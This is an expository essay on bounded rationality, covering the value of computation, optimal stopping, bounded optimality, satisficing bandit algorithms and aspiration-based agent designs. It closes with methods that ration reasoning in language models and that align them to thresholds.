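Suppose a driver expects the motorway to take 30 minutes and the back road 34. She can spend one minute checking the back road, and she thinks the check is equally likely to show a time of 24 minutes or 44. She will take the back road if it shows 24 and the motorway if it shows 44. Her average journey falls to 27 minutes, so the check saves three minutes of driving and takes one. If the possible times were 32 and 36 minutes, the check would be useless, because she would take the motorway either way.

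The general formula for the value of a computation C is

VOC(C) = E[maxₐ Q′(a)] − maxₐ Q(a) − cost(C)

where Q(a) is the agent's current estimate of the utility of action a, and Q′(a) is its estimate after running C. The agent should keep computing as long as some computation, or some series of them, has a positive value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the whole process as a sequence of moves in which the agent's beliefs are the positions, every computation has a price, and stopping pays the expected utility of the best action.

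Savage's bettor can guess a digit of π for an average gain of €1, or pay €50 to compute it and be sure of winning €10. The value of computing the digit is therefore €10 − €1 − €50 = −€41.

Good called the time-limited estimates behind such a calculation "dynamic probabilities". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that these estimates cannot obey the laws of probability, because an agent needs computation to obey those laws. Many later attempts to axiomatise bounded rationality have still used ordinary probabilities for the results of unfinished computations.

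### The best place to stop

In a simple search, the same reasoning gives an exact threshold. An agent inspects options one at a time, pays c for each inspection, and can go back to any option it has already seen. The options' values are independent and come from a distribution the agent knows. If the best option so far is worth z, another option worth X helps only if X is greater than z, so the expected gain from one more inspection is E[max(X − z, 0)]. This gain shrinks as z rises. The agent should stop once the gain has fallen to the cost, which happens at the z that solves

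E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The chance that X exceeds z is (100 − z)/100, and when it does, the average excess is (100 − z)/2. The equation becomes

(100 − z)²/200 = c

If each inspection costs 8, then (100 − z)² = 1,600 and z = 60. The agent should take the first option worth at least 60.

This derivation looks only one inspection ahead, which can be a mistake in other problems. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove two results in *Selecting Computations* that make it safe here. If computing once more and then acting is better than acting now, the best plan continues. If it isn't better now, or in any situation that could follow, the best plan stops. In this search, the best option found never gets worse, so once it reaches 60, another inspection will never be worth 8.

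An agent that must inspect an option before taking it, and has no shortage of options, would get these results with different thresholds:

| Threshold | Average number of inspections | Average value accepted | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first) | 1 | 50 | 42 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 70 | 56.7 |
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 59 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 60 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 58.3 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 15 |

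This agent behaves like a satisficer, examining options in turn and accepting the first that is good enough, but it sets its threshold by maximising expected value minus cost. If inspections cost 2 instead of 8, the threshold rises to 80, and if they cost 18, it falls to 40. Simon's house seller changes his price because of the offers he has received, whereas this agent already knows the distribution, so a run of bad options doesn't affect its threshold.

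People's thresholds also seem to respond to their circumstances. In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin asked people to choose from lists of sums written out in words, each worth its answer in dollars. Most people went through the list in order and stopped at a satisfactory amount, which changed systematically with the task. This is consistent with both an optimised threshold and Simon's adjustable aspiration level, so we can't tell from the experiment alone which one people use.

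The table gives some support to Simon's view that a rough aspiration level is enough, since any threshold between 50 and 70 does less than 2 units worse than the best one. Setting the threshold far too high is much worse, and an agent with a wrong model can easily do that. Suppose the agent believes that values run from 0 to 100 when they run from 0 to 50. It will reject everything below 60, never find an acceptable value, and lose 8 units on every inspection. The correct threshold would be about 22. An agent that started at 60 but moved its aspiration level a quarter of the way towards each result would typically be willing to accept a value below 50 after two inspections.

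### Computations that settle nothing

In this search, a single inspection reveals exactly what an option is worth, but most computations provide only partial evidence. A program that plays the board game Go, for example, can judge a move by simulating many random games that begin with it, and each result adds a little evidence about how good the move is.

An agent that looks only one simulation ahead can then stop too early. Suppose it can take a safe option that succeeds 70 percent of the time, or a risky one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. One simulated success would raise its estimate for the risky option to only 67 percent, so one simulation can't change its choice. Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 75 percent, 5 points above the safe option. The chance of this is one in three, so being able to run two simulations raises the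 agent's expected success rate by 0.05/3, or about 0.017. If a success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts 0.001 from the payoff, the agent should start simulating even though the first simulation has no value by itself.

Hay and colleagues show that, contrary to common sense, it can be right to spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose an agent must choose between a safe option that succeeds half the time and a risky one whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. A simulated success and a simulated failure of the risky option cancel out exactly, so after one of each the agent has used two simulations and has the same beliefs as before. If it was right to simulate then, it is right to simulate again, and this can go on without limit.

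The rule does hold on average. Knowing the risky option's true rate would be worth 1/12, because half the time it would let the agent choose an option with a success rate of two thirds instead of one half. If each simulation costs 0.001, an optimal agent will therefore average at most 83 simulations, though an unlucky agent may run many more.

Hay and colleagues wanted to improve how Go programs chose simulations. Many programs used methods designed for a gambler choosing which slot machine to play next. A gambler loses money by playing a bad machine, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. These methods therefore run too few simulations of moves that look bad but might be good. They also have no rule for when to stop simulating. Rules based on the value of computation did better than a standard gambling method, both in single choices and in Go.

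These rules were approximations, because finding the best sequence of computations is usually too hard. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) makes the same point and adds that doing some metareasoning can be better than doing none or trying to do it perfectly.

### Who decides how long to decide?

If the agent has to choose its computations, it could also think about how to choose them. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She can pick an amount, first pick a method for working out the amount, or first consider how to pick a method. Each step takes effort, so each seems to need a decision about whether it is worthwhile, and these decisions have no obvious end.

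The threshold of 60 has the same problem. Suppose calculating it uses resources worth 2 units. An agent that does the calculation ends up with 58, while one that guesses 50 ends up with 59. Guessing is better here, but an agent can be sure of that only after doing the calculation.

The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that at some point the agent should stop deliberating and take a satisfactory action. Thorstad replies that a satisficing agent still has to set an aspiration level, decide where to search first and decide how to adjust the level, and that it could deliberate about each of these choices. Others have tried to prove that the series of decisions about how to decide settles on an answer if it continues to infinity. Thorstad doubts that what happens at infinity has much to do with agents with limited resources, since each further level of deliberation is harder to think about and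 adds less.

### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), avoid the regress by moving the optimisation from the agent to its designer. A machine M can run a certain set of programs, L(M), and each program l has an average utility V(l, M, E) over a range of environments E. The best program is

l* = the l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E)

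An agent that runs l* on M is bounded-optimal. Russell and Subramanian use a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory as an example. No program can instantly find the perfect move in every position. But only finitely many programs fit in the memory, so at least one of them must have the best average result under tournament rules. Such a program may use simple rules of thumb and needn't do any metareasoning.

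Their main example is a machine that sorts letters and must read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it can use a fast method that takes 5 seconds and has an expected quality of 0.5, or a slow one that takes 7 seconds and has an expected quality of 0.7. If each letter arrives exactly 8 seconds after the last, both methods finish in time and the slow one is better. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds, the slow method finishes in time in only 30 percent of cases, so its expected quality falls to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The fast method finishes in time in half of cases and is better, with an expected quality of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

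The designer makes this comparison once, and the machine then uses the result for every letter. This ends the regress for the machine, but the designer still has to find the best program, which Russell and Subramanian could do only for very simple machines. The designer must also know the machine, how often each kind of environment occurs, and the utility function. If letters start arriving faster than expected, the program may no longer be the best, and it may not detect the change.

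Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, which a program meets if it does at least as well as any rival in sufficiently complex environments when its own machine is made some fixed number of times faster. They build one that handles many different deadlines by running a series of programs, each designed for twice as much time as the one before. If there is no deadline but delay steadily reduces the value of an answer, the program stops when its answer reaches a required quality, which they call an "aspiration level". This works like Simon's aspiration level, except that it has been calculated from a known environment.

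### Applying the idea to people

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use the same idea to explain human thinking in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They assume that people use the mental procedure h that maximises

E[u(result of h)] − cost(h)

among the procedures the brain can run. A researcher describes the problem that people face, lists the procedures they might use and what each costs, works out the best one, and compares it with what people do. If the prediction is wrong, the researcher revises the assumptions about procedures or costs and tries again.

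The approach can explain why very little thinking may be enough. Suppose someone is choosing between two answers for a prize of 10. Each time she imagines how things might turn out, she gets a hint that is right 70 percent of the time. One hint gives her a 70 percent chance of winning, and following the majority of three hints gives her 78.4 percent. If each hint costs 0.5, she nets 6.5 on average from one hint and 6.34 from three, so one is better. If the prize were 100, three hints would be better, netting 76.9 on average compared with 69.5 from one.

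Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues tested a prediction of this kind in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2018). When people estimate a number, they often start from a first guess and don't move far enough from it. If they stop adjusting because further thought isn't worth the effort, they should adjust more when the penalty for mistakes is high and less when the penalty for taking time is high. Two experiments varied these penalties separately, and people's adjustments changed as predicted in both respects.

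Such tests are important because nobody can directly observe how much people lose by thinking longer. A researcher who chose a value for this loss after seeing the behaviour could make almost any behaviour look optimal. Predicting how behaviour will change when the loss changes is a more demanding test. The researcher still has to know which procedures the brain can run and what problems it usually faces. The theory also doesn't explain how people find the best procedure. Learning or evolution may have found it for them, in which case it may suit past environments better than the present one.

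### Judging the action and the thinking separately

Thorstad thinks Simon's idea of procedural rationality conflates the rationality of an action with the rationality of the deliberation behind it. In his example, someone booking a hotel room for a conference wants one that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and serves breakfast. She takes the first that qualifies, which turns out to be barely adequate, and passes over an excellent $100 room six miles away. Choosing this way may have been rational, since comparing every hotel would have taken too long. Thorstad says booking the worse room was still irrational, because another choice had higher expected utility.

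On his view, an action is rational if no available action has higher expected utility, and a way of deliberating is rational if no other way has higher expected utility after accounting for the resources each uses. The same standard applies to ways of choosing how to deliberate. The resources used in thinking matter when comparing methods of deciding, but not when comparing the options themselves, such as hotel rooms. An agent faces only the levels at which it has options, which for a human may be the first few, and it doesn't have to solve them all together, so there is no infinite series to complete.

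This removes the paradox from the regress but doesn't tell the agent how to decide. Applying Thorstad's standard requires knowing the expected utility of every action and every method of deliberating. A critic looking back at the hotel booking may be able to know this, but the traveller didn't know about the better room, so advice to book it would have been no use to her. Thorstad accepts that in most contexts the quality of her deliberation deserves at least as much attention as the quality of her choice.

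### When the agent can't compute expected values

All these replies use expected utilities that someone can calculate, at least in principle. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows that calculating them can be hard even with only a few actions and possible states of the world. An investor may understand exactly how a company produces its accounts but not know how likely a given set of accounts would be if the company were sound or unsound. Liu proves that no fast method can always find the best action from such evidence, unless one action is best in every state. The proof assumes P ≠ PP, a widely believed conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly.

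Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. Suppose buying shares pays 10 if the company is sound and 2 if it isn't, while holding cash pays 6 either way. An investor who ignores the accounts and holds cash always gets at least 60 percent of the best expected payoff. Liu's results imply that no fast deterministic method can guarantee even 61 percent for every possible set of accounts, assuming the conjecture that P ≠ NP. These are worst-case results, so many real accounts may be easy to interpret. If the number of possible signals is limited and the investor needs a good result only most of the time, drawing random samples works well.

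*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard for agents that can't calculate these values. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In round t it chooses an option, estimates that it will receive eₜ, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which could be all the programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis specifies a recommended option and a promised reward. The standard requires the agent to meet two conditions.

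- It must not go on overestimating. The average of eₜ − rₜ over all rounds so far must end up at or below zero.
- It must test hypotheses that keep promising more than its own estimate. To test a hypothesis, it follows the recommendation and compares the reward with the promise. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

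An agent could satisfy the ban on overestimation by always expecting nothing if it had no duty to test, and it could avoid testing anything by always expecting the maximum if there were no ban. An agent that always chooses the option with the highest of many noisy estimates, and believes that estimate, breaks the ban because of the optimiser's curse.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take a known reward x or bet on a different remote binary digit of π, which gives a reward of 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends taking x and predicts a reward of exactly x. Its prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and predicts a reward slightly below 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet yields 0.5 on average, so this prediction also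 holds up and the agent's estimate must eventually be about 0.5 or more. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, its average reward must match its average estimate. It must therefore bet when x is below 0.5 and take x when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can meet the standard by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. If it promises 0.8 and earns 0.5, it loses 0.3, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth. Small allowances let them bid again from time to time. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and in all but trivial cases the same amount isn't enough.

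They also prove that if one option always guarantees some reward that the agent can recognise, the agent will come to earn at least that much on average. The same is true of an option whose rewards have a known average but look random to the agent, as the digits of π do. When two such agents play a game against each other, they can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. For example, they can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each would do better in a single round by betraying the other. The theorem doesn't predict that they will.

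All these guarantees hold only in the limit, so the agent may bet badly on π for its first million rounds and still meet the standard. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, and argue that no theory could specify the best use of, for example, ten hours of computing time on any given problem. The agent also considers only the reward from its present decision. The requirement to test hypotheses is therefore dangerous where mistakes are permanent, because a hypothesis might recommend an action that ruins every later choice.

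Unlike bounded optimality, this approach relies on the agent's experience rather than the designer's knowledge. It resembles Simon's changing aspiration level, since believable promises raise the agent's estimate and disappointing rewards lower it, though Simon did not prove that his adjustments would lead to good results.

### Language models that ration their reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This often improves the answer, but each token (a word or part of a word) takes time and money to generate. Long reasoning is wasted on an easy question, so researchers have trained models to reason only when it is likely to help.

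*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's formula directly. The training reward increases with how much a chain of reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, and decreases with the chain's length. The model produces several chains for each question and learns from those with the highest reward. In tests on three models, the method used 20 to 37 percent fewer tokens than standard ways of eliciting or training reasoning, with about the same accuracy.

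In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between reasoning at length and answering at once. A direct answer earns a small bonus, δ, so the model gains by reasoning only if this raises its chance of being right by more than δ. The bonus has the same role as c in the search example. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, training reduced average response length by 53 percent across three sets of mathematics problems and raised average accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. On grade-school problems, average length fell from 978 tokens to 480 and accuracy rose from 79.0 to 83.1 percent. On problems from a much harder competition, average length fell from 12,073 tokens to 6,679 and accuracy rose from 29.4 to 31.0 percent, though that test has only 30 problems.

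The researchers set a penalty for each token, and these models learned during training how much to reason, rather than calculating the value of reasoning for each question. This makes the method closer to bounded optimality than to metareasoning at the moment of choice. What the models learned may not work on questions unlike those used in training. The training also used correct answers, which are available in mathematics but harder to get for a question such as whether to accept a job.

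It is fairly easy to use less computation than a model that always reasons at length, since a lower fixed limit might save just as much. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes a stricter test, in which an agent that adjusts its effort as it goes should do better than a well-chosen fixed schedule with the same total budget. If it doesn't, the effort of deciding how much to think has cancelled out the benefit.

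The division between thinking and acting is also less clear for an agent that operates a computer. It may have to click on something to see more information, and the click can change the state of the program. Russell and Wefald's formula counts only the cost of a computation and its effect on the agent's choice, so an agent that applies the formula to clicks has to add their side effects. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) compares the costs and benefits of reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking results for agents that use graphical interfaces.

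### What Simon would accept and reject

Simon had already accepted that a theory of rational choice should account for the resources that computation uses, and he had himself called for a shift from ideal decisions to workable procedures. Russell and Subramanian argue that he never provided a general method for designing them, and with bounded optimality the designer at least knows what to look for.

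Simon objected to treating limited rationality as ordinary optimisation with an added cost. The threshold of 60 and the best acceptance price for the house both depend on information that he thought agents usually lack, so the theory would replace one unrealistic demand with another. Gigerenzer recalled Simon saying, half in jest, that he had considered suing people who used "bounded rationality" to mean ever more elaborate models of optimisation.

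The calculation also assumes that the options are given in advance. The students who faced Modigliani's hot-dog problem tried to invent new options, and the value of looking for an option nobody has thought of yet is hard to estimate.

How serious these objections are depends on how often the decision recurs. The operator of a letter-sorting machine can measure arrival times over millions of letters and choose a program that suits them. An agent that meets the standard of Oesterheld and colleagues can start without such measurements, but its guarantees depend on an endless series of decisions. Simon's seller, who has only one house to sell, can rely on neither the measurements nor the guarantees.

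## Algorithms that aim at a target instead of a maximum

An agent that doesn't know what its options are worth can't calculate the best time to stop searching, but it can still work towards a given target. Some algorithms use the target to decide when to stop exploring and settle on one action. Others plan sequences of actions so that a quantity ends up close to the target.

### Learning which action is good enough

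Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines, each with an average payout he doesn't know. In each trial he plays one machine and sees only its payout. If he keeps to the machine with the best record so far, he may never discover a better one, but if he keeps trying them all, he wastes plays on bad ones. Researchers usually score a method by its regret, which is the gap between the best machine's average payout and that of the machine he played, added up over all trials.

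Risk-sensitive satisficing, or RS, is a rule for such problems that Takahashi, Kono and Uragami introduced in 2016. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, give it in this form:

Iᵢ = (nᵢ / N) × (r̄ᵢ − S)

Here S is the aspiration level, r̄ᵢ is the average reward from action i so far, nᵢ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of trials. An action's value is its share of past trials times the amount by which its average reward exceeds or falls short of the aspiration level. The agent always takes the action with the highest value.

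Suppose the target is a success rate of 0.6. Machine A has paid out in 5 of 10 plays, and machine B has failed in its only play, so both fall short. If B then pays out twice running, the values change like this:

| Plays of A (wins) | Plays of B (wins) | Value of A | Value of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (5) | 1 (0) | −0.091 | −0.055 | B |
| 10 (5) | 2 (1) | −0.083 | −0.017 | B |
| 10 (5) | 3 (2) | −0.077 | +0.015 | B |

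B has the worse record at first, but the agent tries it because B's shortfall from the target comes from a single play. After two wins, B's success rate is 0.67, above the target. A large share of past trials now raises B's value instead of lowering it, so the agent settles on B.

N is the same for every machine, so dropping it simplifies the arithmetic without changing the choices. The agent then ranks the machines by nᵢ(r̄ᵢ − S), a running total to which each play adds its reward minus the target. Here a win adds 0.4 and a loss subtracts 0.6. A's total stays at −1 while B's climbs from −0.6 to 0.2. If B loses the next play, its total drops to −0.4, which is still above A's, so the agent stays with B.

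When two machines both average above the target, the agent may prefer the worse one. If the target is 0.6, a machine that has averaged 0.7 over 50 plays has exceeded it by a total of 5, and one that has averaged 0.9 over 5 plays has exceeded it by a total of 1.5, so the agent stays with the first. The rule is named after a similar pattern in foraging animals, which tend to choose variable food sources when their expected intake is below what they need and reliable ones when it is above.

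If the target lies between the true averages of the best and second-best machines, the best machine's total rises on average with each play and every other machine's total falls. The agent therefore can't stay on a bad machine forever, and Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved in 2019 that its regret never passes a finite limit. Such a target gives the agent information that separates the best machine from all the others. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that, without such information, a method that does well on every problem must let its regret keep growing, if only slowly.

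Shinriki and colleagues also point out that the rule resembles Bayesian shrinkage. Adding S to every value leaves the choices unchanged and turns each value into an estimate of the action's reward:

qᵢ = (1 − nᵢ/N) × S + (nᵢ/N) × r̄ᵢ

RS pulls an agent's estimates towards its target, whereas a Bayesian agent pulls them towards what such options are usually worth. As an RS agent keeps trying other actions, its estimate of an abandoned action drifts back to the target, even though the agent has forgotten none of the data. This could be tested in animals, though nobody has yet compared their behaviour with the model. An animal whose needs rise should start to place a higher value on the food sources it has given up on.

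### Comparisons with other methods

RS has done well in simulations whose designers gave it a suitable target. In *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025) combined it with a neural network for problems where each trial includes a description of the situation, such as choosing an advertisement for a particular website visitor. They tested it on artificial data and on sensor readings from the space shuttle. The methods they compared it with included versions of Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average reward for each action from a probability distribution updated with past results, then takes the action with the highest draw. Others used the UCB method, which adds a bonus to the average reward of any action it has seldom tried.

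Averaged over 100 runs of 10,000 steps, the satisficing method had the lowest regret on both datasets. But Ito and colleagues set the target by hand and built the artificial data so that one target would suit every step. They also tried several ways of estimating an action's share of past trials and used the one that performed best. The competing methods had no target, so the results don't show that satisficing would do best if nobody knew in advance what a good reward was.

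In 2026, Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of eight machines with random success rates. They first set the target halfway between the success rates of the best and second-best machines. RS then had lower regret than SAT-UCB+, another satisficing method, which chooses among the machines whose records meet the target and, if none do, explores as UCB does. They plotted Thompson sampling as a baseline but did not claim that RS beat it. Setting the target this exactly requires already knowing roughly how often the best machines succeed.

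They then raised the target to 1, which is out of reach unless a machine always pays. Each loss now takes 1 off a machine's total and a win adds nothing, so the agent keeps returning to the machine whose total has fallen least. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, it ends up playing the worse machine two times in every seven, however long it continues. Its regret therefore grows linearly, as it did in the simulations. A target of 0.85 would also be out of reach, but the agent would play the worse machine only one time in eight.

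Simon's remedy was to lower the aspiration level when nothing meets it, and Shinriki and colleagues give a formula for doing so. Let g be the machine with the best record so far. For every other machine j, the agent calculates

Sⱼ = r̄g + wⱼ/(1 − wⱼ) × (r̄g − r̄ⱼ), with wⱼ = exp(−nⱼDⱼ)

where Dⱼ measures how far j's success rate is from g's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The agent takes the largest Sⱼ as its new target, unless the original target was lower. Suppose g has a success rate of 0.8 and its only rival has one of 0.5. The target stays at 1 after two plays of the rival, falls to about 0.84 after ten and is barely above 0.80 after twenty.

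With this adjustment, RS had lower regret than SAT-UCB+ even when it started from a target of 1. However, the proof that regret stays finite doesn't cover a moving target. The formula also never raises the target above its starting point. If the agent starts with a target of 0.6 and settles on a machine that pays 0.7 when another pays 0.9, it will lose 0.2 per play and never look for the better machine, because 0.7 already meets its target.

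### Planning for a stated total

An RS agent treats its target as a minimum. The SatisfIA project, which Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that also treat overshooting the target as a failure. The team regards maximisation as unsafe unless the objective matches what people want. Even a small omission can matter a great deal, because the plan that maximises a measured quantity may sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out. The team's working rule is therefore that an agent should not maximise any function of the world's state or history, though it may optimise a property of its own decision rule, such as how random its choices are.

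*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes a goal as a set of acceptable expected totals. For example, a shopper might accept every combination of apples, oranges and cost in which the fruit adds up to ten pieces and the cost is at most €10. The agent never combines fruit and money into a single score. The set must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

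Simon's separate thresholds for each component are a special case of a convex target set. Under those thresholds, the job-seeker had to turn down €90,000 because of a 50-minute journey. Another convex set could let her accept one extra minute beyond 45 for every €5,000 above €40,000, which would allow 55 minutes at €90,000. She would then have to state an exchange rate between salary and travel time, but only for jobs near the edge of what she would accept.

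The method is easiest to follow with a single quantity and an exact target. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, start by having the agent calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each state and after each action. It then repeats four steps:

1. For each action, find the reachable total closest to the current target.
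2. Pick one action for which this figure is at or below the target and one for which it is at or above.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the two figures average out at the target.
4. After seeing the next state, set a new target at the same relative position within the range reachable from there.

Suppose the target is 6, one action can lead to expected totals from 0 to 4, and another to totals from 7 to 10. The reachable totals closest to the target are 4 and 7, so the agent takes the lower action with probability 1/3 and the higher one with probability 2/3, because 4 × 1/3 + 7 × 2/3 = 6. After the lower action it must aim for 4, the most it can then get, and after the higher action it must aim for 7, the least it can then get. Here, an agent designed to avoid extremes will maximise or minimise for the rest of the task.

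The fourth step matters when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Heitzig and colleagues, a household robot goes to buy apples on a bus that reaches the market before closing time in two cases out of three. At the market it can buy three apples or six, so its expected total can be anywhere from 2 to 4. A target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. If the bus arrives in time, the range becomes 3 to 6 and the new target is 3.75, again a quarter of the way up. The robot meets this target on average by buying three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. If the bus is late, the robot gets no apples. The expected total is therefore 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, which matches the original target.

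The fourth step keeps the relative position the same, so the new targets always average out to the old one. Heitzig and colleagues use this to prove that the agent meets any target within its reach if its model predicts correctly.

### Several quantities at once

With several quantities, the combinations the agent can reach form a complicated shape. Dima and colleagues approximate it with a simplex, which is a triangle for two quantities, a tetrahedron for three, and a shape with d + 1 corners for d quantities. Each corner is the result of one fixed plan. For each action it is considering, the agent moves the set of acceptable totals, and shrinks it if necessary, until the set fits inside that action's simplex. The agent then mixes the actions so that the average result is still acceptable, and carries the set over to the next state in much the same way.

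One of the actions in this mixture can be any action, and the agent gives it the highest probability that the goal allows. The other actions cancel out any drift away from the target. Dima and colleagues suggest using this freedom for safety. The agent could favour actions that make the total less variable or that resemble what people normally do. It could also avoid states from which it could cause great disorder in its surroundings if it malfunctioned. They advise choosing at random, with worse-scoring actions made less likely, because choosing whichever action scores best on such criteria would bring maximisation back.

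As with a single quantity, the expected totals are guaranteed to fall within the acceptable set if the model is correct and the goal is attainable. The environment must be finite, and the agent must never return to an earlier state, which the designer can ensure by including the time in each state's description.

The preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. It also requires a search for suitable corners. With d quantities, a search that tried plans in random directions would need 2d + 1 of them on average, and simulations in small random environments suggested that the actual number also grows in proportion to d. After that, the time needed for each decision is proportional to the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of states. If the goal is itself a simplex, the time per decision also grows with the fourth power of d, so doubling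 the number of quantities multiplies it by about sixteen.

Aiming at a target in this way doesn't save computation as Simon's satisficing does. The agent must work out how to maximise and minimise its total to find the range it can reach, so it needs more computation than a maximiser with the same model. Unlike Simon's chess player, it examines every option before choosing one short of the extreme. This gives it some protection against an incomplete objective.

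### Targets and thresholds

A satisficer that wants at least 6 can take an action whose possible results range from 7 to 10 and then aim for 10. Heitzig and colleagues object that such an agent "would thus still be happy to maximize". A target with an upper limit rules this out, but stopping at the first acceptable option doesn't, since that option may be an extreme one.

In Dima and colleagues' planner, a threshold is the special case where the acceptable range extends up to the highest reachable total. Even then, the agent may stop being a satisficer, because the range can shrink during the task until it excludes the maximum. Dima and colleagues contrast their agent with quantilizers, which choose at random among the better actions in a default distribution and so still rank actions on a single scale. They don't consider whether an agent like theirs might get another system to maximise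 for it.

The upper limit protects people only if someone sets it at the right level. A household that eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve can work out how many to buy. Deciding how much economic growth or medical research would be enough is much harder. If the target is close to the highest reachable total, nearly every plan that meets it is close to the maximising plan, and the agent is little safer than a maximiser. Whoever sets the target therefore needs some idea of what is attainable and where the danger begins.

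The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model. If the bus reaches the market in time only a third of the time, the robot brings home 1.25 apples on average, half its target, though it still calculates an average of 2.5. Over many shopping trips it could learn the true rate, but it could not correct for an outcome missing from its list, which is a case of structural uncertainty.

Even with a perfect model, an agent can meet its target on average and still produce unacceptable results. It could meet any attainable target by tossing a suitably weighted coin at the start, then either maximising or minimising throughout. Heitzig and colleagues point this out and give the example of an agent asked to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent might cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities chosen to give the right average.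 Their algorithm prefers intermediate actions, but the theorem about averages holds equally for the coin-tossing agent.

The problem is mild for apples, because a household shops every week and surpluses make up for shortages. An agent making a one-time decision needs further limits. Dima and colleagues let the goal include the probability of an event, so a user can require, for example, that a delivery arrive with a probability of at least 95 percent and cause an injury with a probability of at most one in a million. This works only for the dangers that the user thinks to list. Replacing an exact target with a range can also help. If the target is 5 to 7 instead of 6, the agent could take the higher action and aim for 7 without gambling.

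So far, only proofs and small simulations support this design. Dima and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest the agent could learn the ranges it needs by trial and error. It would have to do this in any environment too large to calculate.

### Thresholds for language models

Developers want a language model's answers to meet several standards at once, such as being helpful and harmless. They often train a separate reward model to score answers on each standard, then maximise a weighted sum of the scores. Chehade and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, propose maximising one score and requiring only that the others reach a threshold. Their method, SITAlign, works while the model is writing and doesn't retrain it, so the thresholds can differ between users.

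They first checked whether a threshold makes sense for harmlessness. They scored answers from a small model, Zephyr-7B, on a scale from −36 to 0 and asked GPT-4 which ones were harmless. They set the threshold at −12 because GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers scoring at least that high to be harmless, though it considered the rest harmful.

SITAlign chooses each token from ten likely candidates. For each candidate z, it has a reference model complete the answer and uses the results to estimate the final score Qᵢ(z) on every standard. It then changes the model's original probabilities π₀(z) to

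π(z) ∝ π₀(z) × exp[(Q₁(z) + λ₂Q₂(z) + …) / β]

where Q₁ is the score to maximise and β controls how closely the new probabilities follow the original ones. The weight λᵢ is zero if the answer would meet threshold i anyway, and rises as far as necessary if it wouldn't.

Suppose two candidates are equally likely at first and β is 1. The first leads to an answer that scores 3 for helpfulness and −16 for harmlessness, and the second to one that scores 1 and −8. Without a threshold, the first candidate has an 88 percent probability, and the average harmlessness is about −15. To raise the average to −12, the method sets λ₂ to 0.25, which makes the candidates equally likely again. Because the threshold applies only to the average, half of the answers still score −16, well below it, and the climate example has the same flaw on a larger scale.

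Chehade and colleagues compared SITAlign with a method that maximises a weighted sum of the scores. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each method's answers were at least as good as those of the unmodified model. On a set of safety questions, where the other standard was harmlessness, SITAlign's rate for helpfulness was higher by 22.3 percent. When the other standard was humour, it was higher by about 10 percent. In one example, a user asks for tools to dismember a body. Both methods refused, but SITAlign also suggested asking a funeral director or medical examiner about lawful ways to deal with human remains.

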